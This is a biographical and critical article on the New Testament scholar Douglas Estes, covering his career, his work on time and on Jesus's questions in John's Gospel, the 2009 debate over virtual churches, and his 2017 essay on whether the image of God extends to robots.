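# Douglas Estes: New Testament scholar and writer on faith and technology

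## Who is Douglas Estes, and where has he studied and worked?

Douglas Estes (born 1972) is an American New Testament scholar and former pastor. He is associate professor of religion at New College of Florida, a public liberal arts college in Sarasota. Most of his research concerns the Gospel of John, which scholars often call the Fourth Gospel. He has also written about technology and Christian faith since 2009, when he published *SimChurch*, a defence of churches that meet online. He edited two books on AI and the Bible that came out in 2026, one of them with a co-editor.

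Estes has no degree in computing. Readers come to him on AI partly for his work in exegesis, the close interpretation of a text, in his case the Bible in its original languages. Language models now translate verses and explain passages for anyone who asks, and only someone who reads the Greek can judge how well they do it. New College of Florida lists the use of AI in biblical interpretation among his research areas, along with John's Gospel, Greek linguistics, rhetoric, narratology (the study of how stories work) and the writings of J.R.R. Tolkien. Since May 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, he has been an advisor to AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious thinkers into debates about the ethics of AI.

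### Education

Estes holds a Bachelor of Science from Virginia Military Institute. AI and Faith's biography, *Douglas Estes, PhD*, gives the subject as chemistry. He then took a Master of Divinity and a Master of Theology at Southeastern Seminary. The Master of Divinity is the usual professional degree for clergy in the United States and normally takes three years. The Master of Theology is a shorter, more specialised degree for graduates, often taken before a doctorate.

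Estes earned his doctorate at the University of Nottingham in England. The bookseller IndiePubs, in its listing for his first book, *The Temporal Mechanics of the Fourth Gospel*, dates the degree to 2006 and gives the field as theology and biblical studies. The Dutch academic publisher Brill issued the book, a study of time in the Fourth Gospel, in February 2008. The author note mentions his background in chemistry, which is unusual for a work of biblical criticism but fitting here, since the book draws on modern physics.

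At some point after Nottingham, Estes did postdoctoral work at the Dominican Biblical Institute in Limerick, Ireland, according to an older author note that the Portobello Bookshop still carries. His more recent biographies don't mention it.

### Sixteen years as a pastor

For much of his career, Estes wrote scholarship while leading a church. When *Temporal Mechanics* appeared, he was lead pastor of Berryessa Valley Church in San Jose, California, and taught at Western Seminary's San Jose campus. He later became lead pastor of Trinity Church in Mesa, Arizona. An undated episode of Social Media Church, a podcast on churches' use of digital media, gives him that title while discussing *SimChurch* (2009), so he held the post in 2009 or later. He taught as an adjunct at both Western and Phoenix Seminary.

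Estes spent sixteen years in pastoral ministry in North Carolina, New York, California and Arizona, according to New College of Florida's *New Faculty Biographies* (2024), which does not name the congregations. The Portobello note, which dates from his time at South University, already gave the same total, so his pastoral career seems to have ended at about the time his full-time academic career began.

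He has kept a formal tie to that earlier work as a fellow of the Center for Pastor Theologians, which supports ministers who also do theological research. This combination is fairly uncommon, because biblical scholars in universities mostly write for one another and pastors rarely have time to publish with an academic press.

### Teaching posts

His first full-time academic post on record was at South University in Columbia, South Carolina, where he was teaching by 2017. The university listed him as assistant professor of New Testament and practical theology, and he also directed its Doctor of Ministry programme. Practical theology is the study of how Christian belief bears on church life and ministry, including preaching, worship, pastoral care and running a congregation. The Doctor of Ministry is a professional doctorate for working ministers, unlike the PhD, which trains researchers. Candidates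 usually finish with a project on a problem in their own ministry. Estes was well suited to running the programme because he had been a pastor and held a research doctorate.

By then, Estes had begun to win support for his writing on science. According to Herald Press's author note *Douglas Estes*, the John Templeton Foundation, which funds work on science and religion, gave him two grants for writing about science, faith and technology. Herald published his *Braving the Future*, on Christian faith and new technologies, in 2018.

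Many of the short biographies still online end with his post at South University, and they cause most of the confusion about his career. He had left by November 2021, when he signed himself in *Didaktikos*, the journal he edited, as associate professor of biblical studies and practical theology at Tabor College, a small Christian college in Hillsboro, Kansas. He signed the April 2022 issue the same way. Later biographies tend to omit Tabor; when New College hired him, it named only Friends University and South University as his earlier employers. The Tabor post also helps clarify his rank at South. The title of associate professor is securely documented for Tabor, whereas South University called him an assistant professor, as does the note *Douglas Estes* on Bible Odyssey, a website about the Bible for general readers.

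Sometime after April 2022, when he was still at Tabor, he moved to Friends University, a Quaker-founded Christian university in Wichita. Friendship Press's author note, *Douglas Estes*, describes him as teaching at Friends and lists a 2023 book among his most recent. He had left Friends by the autumn of 2024. During the same period he also edited books for Lexham Press, a Christian publisher.

Estes then moved to New College of Florida, which announced him in its booklet of new faculty as assistant professor of American religion for the fall semester of 2024. By April 2025 the college's profile, *Dr. Douglas Estes*, listed him as associate professor of religion, the title he still holds. Biographies that call him an assistant professor there are out of date.

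His courses at New College include an introduction to Christianity, a course on the Christian scriptures, "Storytelling in the Gospel of John" and "Theology and Tolkien". He also teaches American religion, especially how it relates to technology and culture. When the college asked why he had come, Estes cited its narrative evaluations, which are written assessments in place of letter grades, and its contract system, under which students agree on a plan of study for each term. He also praised its commitment to free speech and open dialogue.

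Estes belongs to the Society of Biblical Literature, the main North American association of biblical scholars, and the Studiorum Novi Testamenti Societas, an international society for New Testament research. The Societas is more selective, and had admitted him by April 2025. Membership in it is a sign of standing among specialists, though many readers know Estes only from his books for a general Christian audience.

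Biographies of Estes give different totals for his books depending on when they were written. Those from his South University years list six, the number he had written or edited by the end of 2017. Friendship Press and the 2024 New College announcement give twelve. The college's current profile gives fifteen at the top and twelve further down, in older text. Fifteen looks right, because the profile's list of selected books has twelve titles and omits three others. The twelve include a second volume on storytelling in John that was then due in 2025. The three omitted are *Journey Through James* (a short 2021 guide for readers in Southeast Asia) and the two AI books of 2026.

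### *Didaktikos*

While holding these posts, Estes also edited *Didaktikos: Journal of Theological Education*, and he remained its editor when he moved from South Carolina to Kansas. Faithlife, the company that makes the Bible-study program Logos, launched the journal in October 2017 with Estes as its editor. It was a professional magazine for people who teach the Bible and theology and train pastors. The title is a Greek word meaning "skilled in teaching", which 2 Timothy 2:24 uses to describe a servant of God.

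*Didaktikos* was mainly about teaching texts and doctrines, while most academic journals in the field publish research on them. In the first issue, according to Logos's announcement, the historian Mark Noll discussed expertise and empathy in teaching, the New Testament scholar Grant Osborne looked back on forty years in the classroom, and Joanne Jung explained how to write good prompts for online discussions. Other contributors reported on recent work in biblical archaeology, church history and theology, so that professors could keep up with neighbouring subjects. The journal was peer-reviewed and came out four times a year, later from Lexham Press, which Faithlife owns.

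Faithlife paid for the journal's printing and postage and planned to mail it free to professors in the relevant fields across the United States and Canada. Professors elsewhere could read a digital edition. This gave the journal a readership from the start, when a small journal on teaching would normally struggle to find subscribers. It also promoted the company to the people who decide what software seminary students use. The November 2021 issue included an advertisement inviting seminaries to become Logos partners.

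Estes worked with an assistant editor, a managing editor and a board of professors from several colleges and seminaries. The editor commissioned many of the essays, though the journal also took unsolicited proposals. Estes also wrote short opening editorials, and two of them give some idea of him as a teacher. In November 2021 he described taking an undergraduate class on the Pentateuch, the first five books of the Bible, out onto the grass because of Covid, and watching several students yawn in the sun. He then turned to what students can't see of a professor's life, and argued that a lecturer can hide weaknesses of character behind a great deal of information. In April 2022 he wrote about student papers that wander off the point. He wondered whether his own lectures were to blame, and quoted the Roman poet Horace on the value of brevity.

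He also conducted long interviews with senior theologians. In *Paideia and Virtue in the Academy*, he interviewed John Milbank, an emeritus professor at Nottingham, where Estes had earned his doctorate, and opened by asking what it means to teach well. He asked William Dyrness of Fuller Theological Seminary nearly the same question in *William A. Dyrness on Teaching, Culture & the Christian Life*, for the April 2023 issue. Dyrness described teaching as a form of research, because a teacher keeps finding out how students receive an idea. Estes also asked him how a young professor should bring culture into the classroom and how teachers can avoid chasing fads.

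Estes probably no longer edits *Didaktikos*, and the journal itself may have stopped. The latest issue that can be dated with confidence is from April 2023. The newest article on Logos's list of *Didaktikos* articles is from 24 April 2023, but the list covers only articles republished online, so the journal may have continued in print. In November 2025, Lexham Press's submissions page for the journal still described it in the present tense but had no open calls for submissions.

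His biographies suggest the same. New College called him the journal's editor in August 2024, but much of that text matches the Friendship Press note from his time at Friends University almost word for word, so the line about *Didaktikos* may have been carried over with the rest. An earlier biography from AI and Faith also named him as editor while he was at Friends, but the organisation's 2026 version does not mention the journal, and neither does his current profile at New College. Faithlife has apparently not publicly announced that the journal has closed or that someone else has taken over.

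## What did he argue about the Gospel of John?

Estes has made two main arguments about the Gospel of John. The first is that its order of events looks confused because modern readers bring their own idea of time to it. The second is that scholars misread Jesus's questions by treating them as statements.

He made the argument about time in his Nottingham thesis, which Brill published in 2008 as *The Temporal Mechanics of the Fourth Gospel*. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' library catalogue confirms that the book began as the thesis. In a review of one of his later books, a reviewer on the blog Reading Acts wrongly wrote that *The Questions of Jesus in John* did. Estes told Fred Zaspel, in *Interview with Douglas Estes* (2019), that his work on questions began separately, in a conversation with friends about the different ways Jesus speaks.

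### Time

Matthew, Mark and Luke tell much the same story in much the same order, so scholars call them the Synoptic Gospels. John's account often departs from theirs. The best-known case is the cleansing of the temple, when Jesus drives out the traders in Jerusalem. The Synoptics put it in the last days before the crucifixion, while John puts it in his second chapter, near the start of Jesus's public life. Readers have tried to reconcile the order of events since the second century, when Tatian combined the four gospels into one continuous account. Many modern scholars have concluded that the text is flawed, or that several editors worked on it and left noticeable breaks in the narrative.

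Estes thinks these readers commit what he calls the fallacy of assumed time. He explained it in a chapter called "Time" in Estes and Sheridan's *How John Works* (2016), a collection on storytelling in the gospel. Critics who write about genre or character in an ancient text normally define the term first, but they rarely define time because they suppose they already know what it is. Their idea of time comes from watches and calendars, but in John's day clocks were rare and inaccurate, and several rival calendars were in use.

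His argument depends on a distinction between temporal coordinates and temporal markers. A coordinate, such as 11 July 2011, fixes an event within a larger system of measurement, while a marker, such as "the next day" or "after these things", places it only in relation to other events in the story. The Fourth Gospel has many markers but no coordinates. Estes concludes that nobody can put its episodes on a timeline or establish whether Jesus cleansed the temple once, twice or more.

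Estes proposed replacing the timeline with a model of narrative time that borrows from modern physics. He described time as finite, dimensional, deterministic, warped and restrictive, and gave each property its own chapter in the 2008 book. The 2016 chapter covers similar ground more simply.

Time in a story is finite because a writer can tell only a small part of what happened. By Estes's count, the Gospel of John narrates about sixteen weeks of Jesus's life, although its first words go back to the creation of the world. The publisher's description on IndiePubs compares this opening to a singularity, a point, such as the beginning of the universe, where the known laws of physics break down.

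Physicists also treat time as a dimension, like length or height. Some of them infer that we live in a "block universe", in which past, present and future are all equally real. Estes argues that a finished book is much like this, since the crucifixion is already there in chapter 19 while the reader is still on chapter 2. The writer, however, has to fit events that overlapped in life into a single line of words. Estes compares that line to a geodesic, the shortest path between two points on a surface. A long flight's route looks like a detour on a flat map but is the shortest way over a round earth. Similarly, John's move from the wedding at Cana to the temple looks odd to a reader with a timeline, but it was the narrator's most direct way through the story.

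The text is deterministic because the writer has fixed the events in place, and each one helps to explain the next. Estes sees signs of this where one episode refers to another. John 11:2, for example, identifies Mary of Bethany as the woman who anointed Jesus, though the anointing is not narrated until chapter 12. He lists dozens of these cross-references and says they outnumber the "seams" that critics take as evidence of clumsy editing.

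"Warped" comes from general relativity, in which mass bends space and time. Estes argues that the episodes a writer tells at length pull the rest of the story towards them, and that the crucifixion has the strongest pull. A short phrase, by contrast, can hide any amount of time. John writes that Jesus "went down" to Capernaum without indicating how long the journey took or what happened on the way, though readers tend to imagine it as quick and direct.

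Finally, narrative time is restrictive. A writer cannot narrate two events at once, and a character cannot know what the narrator knows. John gets round the second limit by using two "nows", one during Jesus's life, when the disciples misunderstand him, and one after his death, when they look back and understand. John 2:22 has both, since it reports that the disciples understood his words about the temple only after the resurrection. Estes compares this to wearing two watches set to different time zones.

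It is unclear how much the physics adds. This reading does not depend on whether relativity is true, and Estes himself says he uses metaphors and images because time resists definition. Scholars of narrative already had terms for several of these effects, but the terms borrowed from physics make it easier to picture a text whose order is deliberate without being chronological.

The historical side of the argument is easier to test. Estes traces the modern habit to Joseph Scaliger, a scholar who set out in 1583 to place every event in history on one absolute scale. *The Eclipse of Biblical Temporality* (2026) develops this point at length. The article is almost certainly by Estes, since it comes from New College's religion faculty and uses the phrase "fallacy of assumed time". It includes good evidence from Martin Luther, who died decades before Scaliger's work appeared. Luther said of this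 same problem, the date of the temple cleansing, that the gospels follow no order and that the matter was not very important.

But the same article names ancient writers, Tatian among them, who wanted to put events back in their proper order, so the complaint is older than modern chronology. The argument also has a gap. Estes grants that ancient writers understood before and after, which is exactly what John and the Synoptics disagree about. Even without dates, a reader can see that John puts the temple cleansing before most of Jesus's public work and the Synoptics put it after. Estes can answer that John arranged his episodes to suit the story and didn't mean their order to show what happened first. That answer works well for an author who groups events by theme, but less well where a phrase like "after this" links one episode to the next.

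David Rensberger reviewed the book in *Biblical Interpretation* in 2010, and Daniel L. Smith reviewed it in the *Bulletin for Biblical Research* in 2012. The publisher still quotes Rensberger's verdict that it is one of the few truly groundbreaking books in biblical scholarship. Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so the quotation is weak evidence of what Rensberger thought of the argument as a whole.

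### The questions Jesus asks

Brill published Estes's second book on the gospel, *The Questions of Jesus in John*, in October 2012, though some catalogues, including the University of Southern Indiana's, date it 2013. Estes starts from a pattern that he doubts is a coincidence: Jesus's first words in the gospel are a question ("What do you seek?"), and so are his first words after the resurrection ("Woman, why are you weeping?") and the last words that the narrator quotes from him ("What is it to you?").

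He complains that commentators pass over Jesus's questions, or ask what Jesus is *saying* by them when they should ask what he is *asking*. In a 2013 blog interview, *The Questions of Jesus in John's Gospel*, he blamed a Western preference, going back at least to Aristotle, for information. He argued that people learn from childhood to make statements and prove points, and come to care more about answers than questions.

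To correct this, Estes drew on ancient rhetoric and on erotetics, the study of the logic of questions. The logic of statements is binary, because a statement is either true or false. He describes the logic of questions as modal, meaning that a question leaves several possibilities open. "You seek a teacher" is true or false, but "What do you seek?" is neither, and the person who hears it has to consider various answers. A commentator who turns the question into a statement picks one of those answers and discards the rest.

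The way a speaker frames a question can also put pressure on the hearer. Estes gave Zaspel an example: "What books do you like?" leaves the hearer free, while "You do like books, don't you?" pushes for a yes. He thinks this pressure suits the Gospel of John, whose author says he wants readers to believe in Jesus. Most people dislike being told what to believe, but a good question can make them examine a belief. When Jesus asks another character a question, the reader hears it too and may start to answer it. Estes finds two themes throughout the questions, "Whom do you seek?" and "Do you believe in me?"

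He sorts the questions into five types. Open questions simply seek information. As their names suggest, reflective questions prompt thought, decisive questions call for a choice, responsive questions react to what someone else has said, and coercive questions push the hearer towards a particular reply.

The classification matters most where Estes disagrees with the usual reading. In John 8:46 Jesus asks his opponents, "Which of you convicts me of sin?" Commentators usually call this a rhetorical question that implies nobody can. Estes argues that Jesus is asking for information and that the question "very much does seek an answer". On his reading, Jesus invites his opponents to produce their evidence, and their failure to do so counts against them. His approach is harder to apply to John 18:4, where Jesus asks the party that has come to arrest him, "Whom do you seek?" The narrator has just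 explained that Jesus knew everything that was about to happen, so Jesus can hardly need the information.

Estes applies his method to a whole exchange in the trial before Pilate, the Roman governor. The fullest published account of his reading is Ardel Caneday's review of the book for The Gospel Coalition. In John 18:33 Pilate asks, "Are you the King of the Jews?" This is a polar question, meaning one that calls for a yes or a no, and Pilate expects it to force Jesus to commit himself. Jesus can't simply say yes without sounding like a rebel against Rome, or no without disowning the title.

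Jesus gives neither answer. He asks whether Pilate is speaking for himself or repeating what others told him. Linguists call this an opposing-turn question, one asked when it is the speaker's turn to answer, as when someone responds to "Where do you want to go for lunch?" with "Why are you asking me that?" It is also an alternative question, and both of the replies it offers Pilate are awkward. If the charge is his own, he has to stand behind it, and if it came from the Jewish officials, he is letting them use him. Estes considers this a more cunning trap than Pilate's, and for the moment Jesus has the advantage.

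Pilate is also skilled in argument, and he takes neither option. He replies with an opposing-turn question of his own: "Am I a Jew?" It is polar, like his first, but the answer is so obviously no that Jesus has only to drop the point. Pilate then says that Jesus's own nation and its chief priests have handed him over, and asks what he has done. Jesus now has to answer, and he speaks of a kingdom that is not of this world. Pilate picks up on the word "kingdom" and asks whether he is a king, and in 18:37 Jesus acknowledges his kingship. Pilate wanted this admission from the start, and in Caneday's account he prevails.

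This result is surprising in a gospel where Jesus usually controls the conversation, and a critic could dispute it. Jesus says "You say that I am a king", which many interpreters take as a guarded answer rather than a concession. Even if Pilate wins the cross-examination, he may come off worse in the scene, because Jesus then turns the subject to truth and the scene ends with Pilate asking "What is truth?" and leaving without a reply.

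In his review, Caneday warmly recommends the book to anyone doing serious research on the Fourth Gospel. He says it had already begun to change his own teaching and suggests that graduate students could find thesis topics in it. He also notes that the book is limited in scope, since Estes lists all of Jesus's questions in John but discusses only a selection, as models for reading the others.

### From one gospel to the whole New Testament

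*Questions and Rhetoric in the Greek New Testament* (Zondervan, 2017) extends the method to Paul's letters and the rest of the New Testament. Estes counts about 1,000 questions there, roughly 15 per cent of its sentences. He points out that Greek grammars regularly discuss the optative, a verb form for wishes and remote possibilities that occurs only about 68 times, but few of them give questions a chapter.

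Estes defines a question by three features: it asks rather than states, it always has some rhetorical effect, and it invites a reply of some kind. The label "rhetorical question" is therefore of little use, since every question is rhetorical to some degree. The earliest manuscripts have no punctuation, so readers have to work out which sentences are questions. He thinks that grammar and other features of the language settle most cases with high certainty.

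The book is a reference work that sorts questions into more than forty categories, grouped by syntax (how the speaker builds the question), semantics (what it means) and pragmatics (where it falls in a conversation and what it does there). Each category comes with Greek and English examples and at least one case study. Estes calls Paul's question in Romans 8:35, "Who will separate us from the love of Christ?", aporetic, meaning that it makes the hearer stop before something too large to take in. He says modern readers quickly answer "nothing" and move on, so they miss the pause Paul intended. He reads Jesus's seemingly rude words to his mother at Cana, in John 2:4, as informal slang, which in a story suggests that two characters are close.

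Elodie Ballantine Emig (2018), who teaches New Testament Greek at Denver Seminary, gave the fullest critical assessment of *Questions and Rhetoric in the Greek New Testament* in the seminary's *Denver Journal*. She called the book an important contribution and agreed that readers who skip the questions to reach the doctrine may lose something essential. She also found some faults in its treatment of Greek grammar. For instance, Estes suggests that a Greek word in Matthew 14:31 could mean "why", "what" or "whom", but the word is neuter and cannot mean "whom".

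Her more serious objection is that, so many centuries later, nobody can confirm some of his claims about how ancient Greek speakers thought. The objection also applies to the book on time, and Estes partly concedes it. In 2013 he said he could not show that ancient people asked more questions than modern people, only that they seemed to think harder about what to ask. By 2019 he was willing to argue "very strongly" that they used questions more often in speech, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. His readings of particular passages don't depend on the broader claim, because readers can check them against the Greek.

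Estes has continued to publish on John in the 2020s. His publication list at New College of Florida includes an article on dualism and paradox in the gospel (2020), a chapter on its unasked questions (2022) and a planned three-volume collection on how readers have received it through history. In the 2026 article on chronology, he returns to the subject of his thesis and compares John with 2 Maccabees, a Jewish history in which the letters carry dates but the surrounding narrative relies on relative time.

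## How did he come to write about technology?

Estes came to write about technology through a question about the church. In 2009, while he was leading a congregation in San Jose, the Christian publisher Zondervan released *SimChurch: Being the Church in the Virtual World*, his second book and his first for general readers. That October he discussed it with Mark D. Roberts (2009), a Presbyterian minister and New Testament scholar, in a blog post also titled *SimChurch*. Estes said he could have written a light description of what online churches were doing, but he used them instead to make readers reconsider what a church is.

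His own church was ordinary. It had little more than a sanctuary, the recession had put a planned educational wing in doubt, and he wanted to hire a children's director long before an online pastor. When some of his members asked how to start a virtual church, he had no full answer, and he told Roberts he didn't know whether they would ever start one. But he feared that Christians would adopt the internet too late, as he thought they had other new technologies in the twentieth century. He wondered how different the world might be if a few average churches in Los Angeles had opened a film studio in 1920.

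### What *SimChurch* claimed

A virtual church is a congregation whose main meeting place is an online or simulated space. A physical church that has a website or streams its Sunday service is not one. The clearest examples in 2009 were in Second Life, an online world that people explore through on-screen figures called avatars. Tim Hutchings (2010), in *The Politics of Familiarity*, described an Anglican cathedral that opened there in 2007, with simulated stone walls, pews and stained glass. It had a core of several dozen regulars who spoke to one another daily.

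Much of the public argument was about a borderline case, the internet campus, which large American churches had begun to launch in 2007. These campuses show videos of the band and the sermon at fixed times, and viewers talk in a chat room with a pastor assigned to them. According to Chad Hall's report *Church … Virtually* (Christianity Today, 2010), one of the first reached about 5,000 people a week. More than 50,000 internet addresses connected to it each week, but only about one in ten stayed for the whole service. Estes defended both internet campuses and churches in virtual worlds, which helps explain why he and his critics sometimes seem to be discussing different things.

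He began with a missionary argument. In 2009 he estimated that some 70 million people were regularly active in virtual worlds, many for twenty hours a week or more, and that churches were engaging far less than 1 per cent of them. He called the virtual world the largest "unreached people group" on earth, a missionary term for a population with few or no Christians. He also compared it to a new landmass discovered off the coast of Africa, where Christians would surely plant churches.

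Nick Lannon (2011), in *"Real-World" Church*, a review for the magazine *Modern Reformation*, pointed out an obvious weakness in the comparison, which is that the citizens of the new land already live in a known one. Roberts, in *The Challenge and Opportunity of Virtual Church* (2009), a series of posts about the book, made the same point about the 70 million, since churches were surely reaching some of them offline. The figure measures how little churches did inside virtual worlds, not how many of the people there had no contact with Christianity. Lannon thought Estes should have claimed only, as he does later in the book, that some people might be easier to reach in a virtual church.

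Estes also predicted that within a few decades the virtual world would equal or surpass the real one in many parts of life, and that people would find love, do business and worship there. People now do all of this online, but mostly through phones and ordinary websites. The kind of immersive worlds he had in mind remain a smaller part of the internet.

### The dispute of October 2009

Estes made his case briefly in *In Defense of Virtual Church*, an essay that Leadership Journal, Christianity Today's publication for pastors, posted on 22 October 2009. He wrote that several churches had told their staff to avoid the word "virtual" because people took it to mean fake. Estes replied that it means synthetic. In a virtual church, he argued, real people meet in an artificial space, so the word describes where they meet, not whether they are a church.

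He then argued that a church is people in communion with God. If so, the building is irrelevant. Christians can meet in a cathedral in Cambridge, a bar in Portland or the shade of a banana tree in Arusha, and he saw no reason to treat the internet differently. He added that nothing in the Bible rules out an online church, and that new forms of church have always gone through a period when others attacked them as invalid.

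Critics also complained that members of a virtual church never really know one another. Estes answered that every virtual church he had come across worked hard to add baptisms, small groups and mission trips. These churches met mainly, but not only, online, though he insisted that a purely virtual church wouldn't be wrong. He also rejected physical contact as the test of real community. People in very large churches can avoid touching anyone, he joked, and God is present in every congregation although nobody can see or hug him.

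Five days later the same site published a reply, *Virtual Church is STILL a Bad Idea* (2009). The online copy has no byline, but *October Web Exclusives* (2009), Christianity Today's index for the month, lists Bob Hyatt as the author. Hyatt was pastor of the Evergreen Community in Portland, Oregon, so Estes's remarks about bars in Portland and "tragically-hip" pub churches were probably aimed at him.

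Hyatt mainly complained that Estes had misread his critics. Estes had written that they rejected online churches for not looking or feeling like church. Hyatt worried about nearly the opposite, that online church is too much like what Americans already want from church, namely a celebrity preacher and few demands. Two months earlier, in *There Is No Virtual Church (Part 1)* (2009), he had called internet campuses "just church enough to be dangerous" because they offer the pleasant parts of community without the difficult ones. Someone watching at home never has to listen to another member describe a hard week, and doesn't see needs they might offer to help with. Hyatt was right that Estes's essay did not answer this.

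Hyatt also questioned the argument about place. He agreed that it doesn't matter where a church meets, but he doubted that people who watch the same video in separate homes are meeting at all. People in a cathedral, in a bar or under a tree are in one another's company. Estes assumed that the same is true online, which was the point in dispute. Estes's argument about God works against anyone who thinks that only physical things are real. But even if God is present everywhere, as Christians believe, it doesn't follow that two people can be fully present to each other through a screen.

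Hyatt took the baptisms and mission trips as a concession. He argued that if virtual churches need them to build real community, then real community needs people to be physically close. He wrote that he had met his own wife online, but that a marriage that stayed online would leave out something vital. Estes could reply that a church may do different things in different places, as physical churches do. This is a reasonable defence of the churches Estes had visited, but it doesn't support a church that meets only online.

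Other readers thought the essay weaker than the book. First Things' *A Virtual Argument for the Virtual Church*, a blog post from a conservative religious magazine, accused Estes of arguing with nobody in particular. First Things' *People of the Fad*, by a writer who opposed online church, agreed that the essay was not his best work. The writer had read two or three chapters of the book and recommended it for separating the different meanings of "online church", but found the arguments against online church no more persuasive than those for it. Lannon, who read the book, instead complained that Estes seldom quotes a specific opponent, takes most of the criticism he answers from two sources, and ends sections with strings of unanswered questions.

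### Baptism, communion and physical presence

The hardest practical problem was the sacraments, rites such as baptism and communion that Christians perform with water, bread and wine. Estes counted them among the things that make a church legitimate, along with church discipline, the correction of members who do serious wrong, so he had to show how a virtual church could provide both. He argued that baptism doesn't strictly need water, or communion real bread and drink, and Roberts found this argument stronger than it sounds. But several of Estes's proposals required other people to be there in person, and by Lannon's account most of them amounted to visiting a physical church.

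Churches were already improvising baptisms for people at a distance. Hall reported that the internet pastor of Flamingo Road Church, near Miami, sometimes said the words over the web while a local believer baptised the person in a pool or jacuzzi. Roberts thought that any such solution proved his point that a virtual church is not enough by itself, since it needs physical help. Lannon, an Anglican, suggested instead that Estes could have made the sacraments less of an obstacle by defining a church as any place where someone preaches the gospel.

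Roberts had expected to dislike the book, but he gave it its most sympathetic reading. He called its two-paragraph definition of the church perhaps the best short account he had ever read. He also thought that people could be more honest online than in person. As a pastor in California, he had exchanged searching emails with men who offered only a handshake and a "Have a good week!" when they saw him on Sunday. He concluded that virtual church is real in many ways that count.

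But Roberts did not think virtual church was enough for anyone able to attend in person. Because Christians believe that God became a human being with a body, he inferred that a church without physical presence must lack something essential. Its members can't lay hands on the sick or visit people in prison. In practice his views and Estes's were similar. Roberts was not sure whether Estes disagreed, and quoted a passage near the end of *SimChurch* which says that physical and virtual churches will each do things the other struggles to do.

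Estes differed more sharply from Hyatt on whether the internet changes the people who use it. Hyatt thought online church trains its members in bad habits. Estes told Dan King (2009), in *theology and the simchurch*, that people made the internet "in our image" and shape it much more than they like to admit. He called it an amplifying medium and said that people who care about theology will find others who do, while those who don't will remain indifferent. He gave a milder answer to Shane Hipps, a pastor who argued that online community is mostly a meeting of minds without bodies. Estes compared physical and virtual community to acoustic and electric guitars, which are both real but have different strengths, and said virtual communities should take Hipps's concerns seriously if they wanted to be healthy.

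He also thought that many online churches copied physical ones closely because they were in a cautious "beta phase" that would soon pass. Hutchings, who had studied online churches since 2007, doubted this. One multisite church had built an exact replica of its Oklahoma building in Second Life, including corridors for children's ministries that it didn't have there. Hutchings found that familiar designs and services helped visitors know how to behave and made online worship feel authentic. This partly supports Hyatt's view that online church gave people what they already expected, though it doesn't show that online church harmed them.

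### What he said later

Estes held the same view ten years later. In an April 2019 video discussion, which Dereck and Armstrong (2019) published as *Digital Ecclesiology*, he was asked whether a church can truly be virtual and answered "unequivocally yes". He said that the Bible has no real definition of the church but at least 96 metaphors for it, and that none of them excludes a virtual church. Hyatt had objected to this kind of argument from silence in 2009. Another participant, David Han, observed that whether a church can be virtual and whether it should be are separate questions. Estes had answered only the first, and he allowed that some virtual churches would be weaker than others.

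Two speakers from the Middle East made a stronger case than the metaphors do. A Jordanian who ran an online ministry described converts from Islam who could not safely enter a church building. An exiled Iranian priest had said the baptism prayers by telephone for a man of about 85 while an assistant in Iran baptised him. People like these may have no church except an online one. Roberts had allowed for such exceptions in 2009.

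When Covid closed churches a year later, congregations across the world went online. This was probably the largest test Estes's ideas would ever get, but he seems to have written little or nothing about it. New College of Florida's selected list of his publications includes nothing on the closures, and the only Christianity Today essay it lists for 2020 is about the Christmas star.

### From online church to science

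By then he had been writing about science for several years. He had worked in analytical chemistry, so he had more practical experience of science than most theologians. Roberts learned from his website that he had also co-written two successful contract proposals to NASA. He began publishing essays in Christianity Today in 2017, while teaching at South University. New College lists eight of them up to 2020. They cover robots, planets around other stars, Mars and the possibility of extraterrestrial life, and less scientific subjects such as imagination and the questions God asks in the Bible.

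Estes's essay on blood, *Our Blood Exposes Our Physical—and Spiritual—Health* (2018), shows how he approached writing about technology. It won third place and $2,000 in a contest that drew more than 200 entries, according to Christianity Today's *2017 Science Writing Contest Winners* (2018). Estes begins by saying that a reader's body makes 17 million blood cells in the time it takes to read the first sentence. He then predicts that a phone will soon be able to work out a person's medical history from a drop of blood, and ends with words from a well-known hymn about the blood of Jesus. He uses the biology partly to give an old religious image some physical detail.

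He won his two Templeton grants sometime in this period. The Herald Press note that mentions them gives no dates and does not connect them to particular essays or books, but it was written while he was at South University, so he had won both by the time he left.

### Robots and the image of God

The first of the Christianity Today essays, and the most important for his later work on AI, was *Does 'The Image of God' Extend to Robots, Too?* (2017). In Genesis 1, God makes human beings in his own image. The chapter does not define the phrase, and theologians interpret it differently. Some think it refers to an ability that animals lack, such as reason. Others think it refers to a task, because God then puts humans in charge of other creatures. Still others think it refers to a capacity for relationship with God and with one another, and Estes relies mainly on this reading.

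Estes began with *Westworld*, an HBO television series about a theme park full of lifelike robots. Audiences had little sympathy for the robots in the 1970s film it was based on, but the series encourages viewers to care about them. Estes saw a similar change outside fiction. The European Union had just begun to discuss "electronic personhood" for the most advanced machines, and self-driving cars were starting to make decisions that could kill people. He thought such machines had something that at least resembled moral agency, the ability to tell what one should do from what one does. He also cited experiments from 1994 in which people behaved socially towards computers, though he admitted that this doesn't make a computer a person.

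Estes starts from the Christian belief that human beings are sinful, and infers that they can't help building flaws into whatever they create. He argues that if companies design machines only to serve their own interests, AI will magnify the wrongs people already do. In 2009 he had told King that people made the internet in their own image, partly as reassurance that they were still in control, but by 2017 he was using the same idea as a warning.

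The usual remedy is a set of ethical rules. Estes noted that a 2016 White House report called ethics a necessary part of the solution but explained little about how it would help. He thought rules were necessary but insufficient, because morality may distinguish people from animals but does not make them who they are. Following the Dutch theologian Abraham van de Beek, he argued that people discover their identity by looking outwards to God, because when they look inwards they find only an illusion of their own making. Standards of conduct are important in the Bible, but they come second to God's design.

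Estes therefore proposes that makers imitate God. God could have made people merely to serve him, but he gave them the ability to relate and to love. Makers of AI should likewise aim to create things that can relate and love, not only take commands. Estes thinks the people in *Westworld* exploit their robots because they built them to be exploitable. God can't exploit human beings in this way, since he left them free to accept or reject his love. Estes says he means this as a reminder that a creator must sometimes serve what he has created, as Christians believe God did in Jesus, and not as an argument for an "unchecked or parameter-less AI".

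The analogy is most convincing as a point about motives. A company that asks only what a machine can do for its owners will probably build a worse machine than one that also asks how it will treat other people, and readers don't have to be Christian to agree. The analogy is less convincing as a guide to what anyone should build. If flawed makers always pass on their flaws, they will do so even when they copy a better model, and a machine that can love may love possessively or cruelly.

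Freedom is another difficulty. In the story Estes relies on, people use their freedom to turn against God, who can forgive and restore them. Engineers can't do the same for a machine that turns against them, which is presumably why he wants limits. But he doesn't say what the limits should be, or how a machine could obey them and still be free to refuse its makers.

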